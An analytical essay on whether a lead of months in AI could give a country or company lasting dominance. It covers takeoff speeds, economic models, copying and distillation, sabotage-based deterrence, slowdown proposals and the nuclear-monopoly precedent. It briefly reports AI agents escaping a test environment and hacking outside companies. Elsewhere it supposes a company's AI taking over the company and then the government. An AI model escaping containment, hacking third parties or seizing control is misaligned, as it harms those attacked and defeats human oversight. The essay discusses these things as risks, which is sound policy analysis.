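Christiano predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubles within a single year. On his view, by the time the most powerful AI arrives, its owner's rivals will have AI that is nearly as good, and their armies and factories will already be using it. Christiano calls this a slow takeoff. It is slower than the one Yudkowsky expects, but it could still transform the world within a few years.

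Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a takeoff of this kind could still give someone a decisive lead. Since the Industrial Revolution, weapons have improved so quickly that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. A three-year lead should be enough if progress becomes ten times as fast, and a lead of about four months if it becomes a hundred times as fast. Leads of that length are fairly common among technology companies today.

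Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. Suppose a field produces 100 new ideas a year and one company has 100 secret ideas, which put it a year ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, those 100 ideas put the company only about five weeks ahead, and it needs 1,000 to stay a year ahead. When most of the leader's progress comes from public research, everyone speeds up together, which shrinks the lead in time. In the car example, this is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally.

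Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. But one company might not need to outdo the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo guessed that 30 per cent of the strategically important research would probably be enough, if the company had that share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

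The correction might go too far. A reader asked whether the power to dominate depends on how many more ideas the leader has, rather than on how long others need to catch up. If 100 secret ideas are enough to disable a rival's defences, it doesn't matter that the rival would have found them in five weeks. Kokotajlo granted this could be a better way to model the problem. It seems right for a single surprise attack, but less so for a contest that lasts years, because the rival has time to catch up.

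Christiano and Kokotajlo turned out to disagree less than they had thought. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He did not think a single company could do the same. Kokotajlo was imagining a company that took over the government from inside, by lobbying and activism, rather than by war. By then, the company's own AI might already have taken over the company.

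### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, as Tom Davidson discusses in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He starts with an industrial explosion, in which a country's robots and factories build more of themselves. Growth might then get faster as the economy got larger, although he notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

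The simplest equation for this is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size increases growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy. With k at 0.01, an economy of size 8 starts out growing by 8 per cent a year and an economy of size 1 by 1 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
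|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 1.05 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.1 | 36 |
| 12 | 200 | 1.14 | 176 |

Under this equation, the ratio rises from 8 to 36 within ten years, whereas it would stay at 8 if both economies grew by the same percentage every year. The larger economy would become infinite after twelve and a half years, so the equation must stop applying before then.

As with the two cars, the lead in time never changes. The smaller economy would take 87.5 years to reach size 8, and it stays 87.5 years behind throughout, so the example starts with an enormous lead. A rival of size 7 is less than two years behind. Against that rival, the ratio rises only from 1.1 to 1.7 in ten years, then reaches 4.6 two years later. Close rivals also grow apart in size, but mostly at the very end, when the equation is least believable.

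Davidson considers only economics, and leaves out whether other countries would use force, including nuclear weapons, to stop the leader.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to outgrow everyone else, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can safely try to outgrow the rest.

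Davidson thinks the leader in AI could come to produce most of the world's output. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The US share is already 25 per cent, so it can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US would produce 73 per cent of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

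But no country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on firms in many countries, such as the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A country that cut off trade would have to reinvent much of this technology. Davidson imagines that output falls to a third of its previous level everywhere, so a country with 60 per cent of the world economy would still have 60 per cent. It might then accept a few weeks or months of slower growth in return for permanent dominance, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

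The conclusion depends on everyone losing the same proportion of their output. If the leader's output fell to a third while the others' fell only to a half, its share would drop from 60 per cent to 50 and it would lose its majority. The leader might well lose more, because it would have to replace suppliers in many countries while those suppliers could keep trading with each other. Separating gradually would reduce this risk, but would give the others longer to copy the leader's technology.

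### Could rivals copy fast enough?

For Davidson, the most convincing objection is that others can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. Secrets about AI can be even harder to keep. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build.

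The leader's own companies would also have strong reasons to spread its technology. Suppose US companies have superintelligence and Germany has factories and skilled workers. An American AI could guide German workers in using their existing machines to build advanced robots. Both sides would profit, and competing AI companies would rush to make such deals. The first generation of robots would then be in Germany and could build the next generation there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

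Kokotajlo replies that copying happens at human speed. Suppose engineers normally need a year to reverse-engineer a new product and produce their own version. If the leader's technology is advancing at a hundred times the normal speed, the outcome depends on how much AI helps the engineers.

| Speed of copying | Time needed to copy | Ordinary progress the leader makes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 year | 100 years |
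| 10 times normal | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100 times normal | 4 days | 1 year |

In the top row, the copy is far out of date by the time it is finished. Kokotajlo also expects spying to become less useful, because soon no human would know the important secrets.

Davidson answers that the followers would have AI too. Someone who copies a product starts with more clues than its inventor had, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention. That would put the followers in the bottom row. His argument holds if their AI is about as good as the leader's, but Kokotajlo is thinking of a period when it isn't. Davidson accepts that a six-month lag during a very fast intelligence explosion might make copying too slow.

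Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagree about whether followers could catch up. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to slow eventually, so followers would get comparable systems while the leader is still building robots and factories. If that construction takes many years, followers could catch up. Kokotajlo thinks industry would already be growing too fast by then.

A short lead in AI is unlikely to bring economic dominance unless the leader can double its productive capacity much faster than once a year. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's capacity, and everyone else's capacity stays the same for the six months it takes them to get comparable AI. To match the others combined, the leader has to triple its capacity in that time, which means doubling it about every 3.8 months. Davidson estimates that capacity would double once a year in the period soon after AI can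 do most human work. At that rate, six months would raise the leader's share only from 25 to 32 per cent.

### Precedent, space and a single company

Davidson also raises the objection that outgrowing the world sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people each own an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doubts that this would stop a single country, because its government could prevent half of its economy from breaking away. An alliance with a shared ideology might also hold together.

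Forethought's paper tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. Davidson doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. The most likely case is a US-led alliance that tries to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending its existing restrictions on chip exports. A small group that had seized power could also make the effort, with obedient AI running the government.

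Economic dominance might still be temporary. Once the leader approaches the limits of what technology can do, its growth slows and the others catch up. Claiming resources in space could make its dominance permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that was far ahead for a few decades could claim most of the solar system's resources and keep them after others had matched its technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of the world economy could take much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

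A single company would find all of this harder. It might buy a trillion dollars' worth of machines and factories, but the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would overtake everyone else in nine months (2⁹ = 512). If it doubled every year, overtaking them would take almost nine years, and the company would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI the whole time. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to pull ahead this way, but that the idea is less far-fetched than it sounds. A company is easier to coordinate than a country, so it could more easily refuse deals that helped its rivals.

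### RAND's model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead fades and when it compounds. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback keeps widening a lead until the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time. Large outside shocks could still end the advantage. It gives the leader the resources for dominance, but not necessarily the desire to dominate or the power to coerce anyone.

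The model tracks several gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely its economy uses AI, and the hardware gap is how many more chips and data centres it has. When investment is slow to respond, the model also tracks a gap in ordinary capital. A richer leader can buy more hardware, which lets it use more AI, and developers learn from wider use how to improve the technology.

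As long as hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations describe the most important part:

dT/dt = a × T + p × D

dD/dt = q × T + b × D

T is the technology gap and D is the deployment gap. a and b describe how each gap would change if the other were zero, and they are negative when copying and catching up make the gaps shrink. p measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, and q measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

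Suppose a and b are both −0.2, so that each gap would shrink by about 18 per cent a year by itself. If p and q are both 0.1, two equal gaps still shrink, but by only about 10 per cent a year. If p and q are both 0.3, the gaps grow by about 10 per cent a year, even though copying is as fast as before. When a and b are negative, the gaps eventually grow if p × q is larger than a × b.

The model measures gaps as logarithms, so a lead grows faster than those percentages suggest. If the logarithm of a twofold lead grows by about 10 per cent a year, the lead is about 168-fold after twenty years. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would level off at some very large size instead of growing without limit.

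A hardware shortage can help the leader stay ahead, even though it limits how widely the leader can use its AI and so might seem to favour the follower. If the leader's higher income lets it buy chips and build data centres faster than the follower can, the shortage holds the follower back more. In most cases, slow investment only delays the widening of the gap between them.

### How often did the leader stay ahead?

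Nobody knows most of the numbers in the model, so Sytsma ran it 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment adjusted either quickly or slowly. Each of the eight combinations had 500 runs, and each run covered twenty years.

| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Leader becomes 100 times as rich |
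|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| All eight combinations | | 21.1% | 28.3% | 50.6% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap closed. It mainly made widening gaps larger. To become 100 times as rich as an equal rival within twenty years, a leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the runs where the gap widened less than this, the leader was on average about 30 per cent richer at the end, so the "diverging" runs include some ordinary differences between countries.

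These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for *a*, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs. When *a* is positive, a technology gap widens by itself, which Sytsma treats as the sign of an intelligence explosion. This definition is narrower than the usual one, since AI progress could accelerate everywhere while copying kept the gap small.

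Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive a. The gap appeared in roughly 78 per cent of the runs with a positive a and in 5 to 6 per cent of the others. If only a quarter of the draws of a had been positive, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap would have fallen from 51 per cent to less than 25 per cent.

The top of the range is mostly guesswork. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes AI software improve about four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the resulting gain stays with the leader despite copying. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the top of the range would be about 0.2 instead of 0.5.

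In the study's model, an intelligence explosion was sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage. In 82 runs, the leader became 100 times as rich even though its technology gap would have shrunk without further investment. In 80 of these, the leader's extra income paid for hardware that let it use more AI and learn from it. So a leader could extend its lead through investment even without an intelligence explosion, though this looks uncommon in the model.

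### When could the follower still change the outcome?

In the runs with a 100-fold gap, Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. A "denial" policy restricts the leader's chips and supply chains, which slows its research and construction of new data centres. A "containment" policy uses measures such as technical standards and government purchasing rules to limit how widely the leader's AI spreads in other countries.

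| Policy | 100-fold gap avoided when the technology gap widens by itself | 100-fold gap avoided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped most in the difficult cases. When the technology gap widened on its own, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early, but its success rate dropped quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than force. The table only partly supports this, because in the other cases strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial even though both started at the same point.

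The policies also do poorly against a self-widening technology gap partly because of how Sytsma defined them. Even strong denial lowers the parameter *a* by only 0.06, so if *a* starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24 and the gap keeps widening. A policy that cut *a* by 0.3 would do much better in the model, but nobody knows whether any real policy could do that. Such a policy would have to slow the leader's AI research or help the follower copy that research, rather than just make the AI harder to use.

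In the model, AI can replace human workers completely, the strength of each feedback stays constant for twenty years, and there are only two blocs, with no explicit trade in goods between them. Sytsma finds that the advantage can still arise when AI replaces workers imperfectly, though its timing would probably change. Leaving out trade could matter more. If the German factories in Davidson's example build the leader's robots, Germany's income rises along with the leader's, and a model with two separate economies can't show this.

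Like Good, Sytsma assumes that the leader's AI reliably does what its owners want. A country that hurries to stay six months ahead has less time to check that it does.

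## What can those who are not first still do?

Followers in RAND's simulations had the best chance of stopping a runaway lead when they acted early, and the same is probably true of real countries and companies. A follower can copy the leader, sell it something it needs, threaten it, or agree with it on limits. All of these are easier while the leader is only a few months ahead.

### Copying the leader

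Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips, so these models are a good guide to how closely others follow the leading companies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a proprietary model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

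Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This difference may mean that some developers are tuning their models to the public tests. All these comparisons leave out the leading companies' unreleased models, so the true lag is longer.

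Sources disagree on whether open models' lag behind closed ones will shrink. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models are 4.4 months behind, but that the length of tasks they can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects the lag to grow instead, because followers learn from models they can see and query, and the leading companies will show them less.

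One way to learn from a stronger model is distillation, which means training a weaker model on its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. Distillation suits developers who are short of chips, because they can pay for an expensive answer once and reuse it. Chinese military researchers also use it, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

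A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how good the Chinese models would have been without it, so we can't tell from them which account is right.

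In a fast takeoff, distillation would work only while the leader kept selling access to its best models. Anthropic already refuses to serve companies whose majority owners are in China, as Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on its behalf. If a leader kept every new model to itself for six months, distillers would have only badly outdated models to learn from.

A laggard that stole the leader's best model would still need chips to run it. The Decoder reports an estimate, which Anthropic cites, that the Chinese company Huawei will supply 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so their real share is higher. But if the laggard had 4 per cent of the leader's chips, it could run one AI researcher for every 25 of the leader's. With a λ of 0.5, its research would go a fifth as fast, and the gap would start to widen again right after the theft.

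### Bargaining with what the leader lacks

Leicht is mainly concerned with the middle powers, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada and the larger European countries. He argues that, by default, they will get AI's disruption but little of its benefit. He advises them to ask what will stay scarce when intelligence is plentiful. Some scarce things are inputs to AI, such as ASML's machines and South Korean memory chips. Others are needed to turn an AI's designs into products. For example, an AI company that promises to cure cancer still needs somebody to run the clinical trials and build the factories.

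While production is slow, a short lead in ideas doesn't matter much. If an American AI finds a new material three months before a European AI does, and turning it into a product takes 24 months, the American product arrives in month 24 and the European one in month 27. Once factories speed up too, the leader can test each product sooner and use the results in the next one. Leicht expects this advantage to compound.

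Leicht proposes that middle powers build data centres quickly and rent them to American AI companies, on condition that their own citizens and firms get the same models as American customers. He prefers deals with companies to treaties with Washington, since companies with money in foreign data centres would lobby against cutting off the host countries. He also wants governments to screen foreign takeovers more strictly. A country that sells a robotics factory for a few billion dollars now could be giving up its share of the AI economy for decades.

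Countries with other scarce goods can bargain as well. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets, motors and electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them. Within weeks it suspended the controls for a year as part of a truce in which the United States cut some tariffs.

This kind of leverage lasts only until the leader can make for itself what it now buys from others. Since factories take longer to build than to design, a country with good factories could keep its bargaining position for the first year or two of a fast takeoff, then lose it as the leader's robots build new ones. Such a country should ask for payment in things it can keep, such as chips and power stations on its own territory, because the leader may not honor a promise of future access once it no longer needs the country's help.

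British scientists helped to build the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, and the British and American governments agreed to keep cooperating. Congress ended most of that cooperation in 1946. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952, but the United States resumed full cooperation only in 1958, the year after Britain's first hydrogen bomb tests.

Today's equivalent would be middle powers building a leading AI model together. Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need around three million advanced Nvidia chips and, at first, American coding agents. The US government could block both, though the project's members could respond by threatening to withhold ASML's machines. Leicht thinks they could afford the project but probably won't try, because no treasury wants to borrow that much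 without a business case. They would also have to start well before a fast takeoff, which would take much less than four years.

### Threatening the leader's projects

A state that can't match the leader's AI might still be able to damage it. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence based on this. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let itself be dominated, and that a government expecting sabotage has less reason to start such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

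The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. To keep the situation stable, governments would tell each other what would trigger each step, allow some inspection, and put data centres far from cities. The attack would come before the dangerous AI exists, unlike in nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

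Much of the criticism concerns what should trigger an attack. The trigger Hendrycks has suggested is a fleet of thousands of AI systems that do AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that this is very late to react, and that AI takes over research gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. METR's work at Anthropic supports the objection, since even a friendly team with internal data could only roughly estimate the speed-up, and foreign spies would usually know less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that rivals can't observe each other's progress as reliably as the plan requires. Inspections would help, but MIRI argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening attacks, and they can't credibly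 threaten to attack over something they can't see.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence works without precise limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. They also expect automated research to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Suppose spies need three months to notice the research and a government needs two more to decide what to do. That leaves seven months to act if the research takes a year, but none if it takes four months.

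MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can go back to the last saved version of a model and spread their chips over many sites. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. But a laggard may only need to slow the leader down. If it is three months behind, an attack that delays the leader by three months brings them level. The leader can retaliate in the same way. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly.

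As AI improves, it will presumably get better at protecting itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become hard to hack or sabotage, missiles will be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project takes time and money, and that rivals would see it as a sign of hostile intent. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, because those are easier to see. That version could prevent a fast takeoff, but it would also delay many of AI's benefits. In either version, only a few states have the spies, hackers and weapons to make the threat.

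### Agreeing on a slower pace

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees, including senior executives, signed a statement on slowing AI development in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted governments involved because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, a situation that *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

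Earlier that month, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. This incident and the acceleration in AI research persuaded Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for an actual slowdown in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading company, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, adds legal "speed limits" on AI that improves itself but rejects a pause.

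Those who are behind have good reasons to want slower progress, because being three months behind then matters less. A country that isn't building superintelligence could also suffer if someone else lost control of one, without having had any say in its development.

But Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and to stop selling powerful chips to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the US seeks "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei expects China to cooperate while he tries to slow it down. Another Chinese researcher pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

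Leicht, by contrast, thinks an equal slowdown would hurt the United States, whose strategy is a huge bet on AI, and help China, which is catching up in making chips and putting AI to use. Both complaints can be right, because they concern different deals. If both sides slow down, the laggard can catch up when chips can be traded freely, but the leader's advantage in computing power may keep growing if the chip controls stay. An agreement both would sign would probably have to cover chips as well as research.

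The Toda Peace Institute objects that a club of democracies would lack verification and legitimacy, even though an AI disaster would also affect states outside it. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust evaluators invited by American companies. So far the United States and China have taken only small steps, such as a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

Sharing access might make a slower pace more attractive. A middle power would have less to fear from coming second if it were guaranteed each new model a few months after it was completed. But agreements on both access and pace have to come before a fast takeoff, or the weaker side will fall much further behind during the negotiations.

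### The American nuclear monopoly

In a roughly similar case, the United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for about four years, from its first test in July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Only weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it.

The Soviet Union had a lot of help building its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. The US government published a general account of the project in August 1945. Hiroshima had also shown that atomic bombs worked.

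Copying the atomic bomb was no faster than inventing it. American scientists started their first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and Soviet scientists started theirs in December 1946. Each side then took less than three years to build a bomb. Stolen designs saved the Soviet scientists from many mistakes, but they still had to find uranium and build reactors and plants. Similarly, someone who stole an AI model would still need chips.

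The nuclear monopoly didn't give the United States control of the world. The country had only 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though it had no bomb. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted, but most American leaders didn't want another war.

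The two countries also failed to agree on limits. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international body controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Neither would act first and trust the other to follow, and today's argument over chips and the pace of AI development could easily end the same way.

A four-year lead in the most powerful weapon ever built left the rival independent and able to catch up. This should make us sceptical that a lead of a few months in AI would automatically mean domination. But an atomic bomb can't design a better bomb or build a factory, as a superintelligence might. If the monopoly had made American technology advance ten times as fast, four years would have brought forty years of progress, which is more than Kokotajlo's thirty-year threshold for world conquest. AI may also be easier to copy.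 A spy could steal a complete model as a file, which nobody can do with plutonium, and companies sell the public access to their models. However, a superintelligence might be much better at catching spies than the Manhattan Project was.

### Is it worth racing to be first?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, a government must race to stop a hostile rival from getting there first. Anthropic made a milder version of this argument in a 2026 policy paper, arguing that democracies must lead because the leaders will shape the rules for AI.

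Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept Aschenbrenner's premise but reach the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence brings complete dominance, rivals have a strong reason to attack a project before it is finished. If it can defeat any army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. And whoever controls it at home could escape democratic checks, so winning the race might end the winning country's democracy.

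They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. This depends on how likely a government thinks it is to lose control of the AI if it wins. Suppose it values mutual restraint at 10 points, winning with a controllable AI at 15, and losing control at zero. If it sees a 20 per cent chance of losing control, winning is worth 12 points on average, so it races even if it is sure the other side won't. At 50 per cent, winning is worth 7.5, so it would rather hold back if the other side does. Its preference changes at one third. Two governments that agree about how powerful superintelligence will be could therefore still disagree about whether to race.

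Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who expect a very fast takeoff. They acknowledge that if AI improved military power only gradually, other states could keep up, and no single project would be worth a war. That would remove much of the danger, but also much of the reason to race, and a country could then invest in AI as it does in other technologies. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why people treat a small lead in AI models as decisive when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. That's a very good question if takeoff is gradual, but in a fast takeoff those other advantages count only until AI can replace them.

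Katzke and Futerman also note that a rival is less likely to attack if it thinks it can still win. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, so China may still think it can win. A close race may therefore lower the risk of an attack, but it may also make both sides hurry, which raises the risk of losing control of the AI.

A country can still gain from coming second. The Soviet Union built the atomic bomb after the United States and ended the American monopoly. If takeoff lasts several years, a country that gets superintelligence six months late might also end the leader's monopoly. If it lasts only a few months, coming second might be worth very little, and the country's attempt to catch up would have added to everyone's hurry for nothing.

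### Companies and researchers

Companies can't sign treaties or credibly threaten data centres. An AI company that slows down alone mostly just loses customers to competitors. Some agreements to slow down together might break competition law, and Amodei says they would need government support. But copying is easier for companies than for governments, at least while the best open-weight models are only months old. A small drug company can run one of these models on its own computers without asking the leader for anything.

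How long a company outside AI can keep its lead depends partly on what the lead consists of. A battery maker whose advantage is a secret formula could lose it as soon as a rival's AI finds a better one. If its advantage is a working factory or ten years of safety records, even a superintelligence would need time to reproduce it. A battery maker might therefore do well to license its formulas while they are still worth something and put the money into production.

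Individual researchers have the least power to protect a lead, but they can change employers and speak in public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Amodei called for a slowdown four days after the resignation, but his essay gives other reasons, so it's hard to say how much the resignation achieved.

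Researchers can also choose problems whose answers will be useful whoever comes first. The employees' statement says that the world lacks the technical tools to control the pace of AI. One missing tool is a reliable way for one country to check what another is doing in its data centres without learning its secrets. Both a treaty and a system of deterrence would need it, and a small university team could work on it without a leading AI model of its own.
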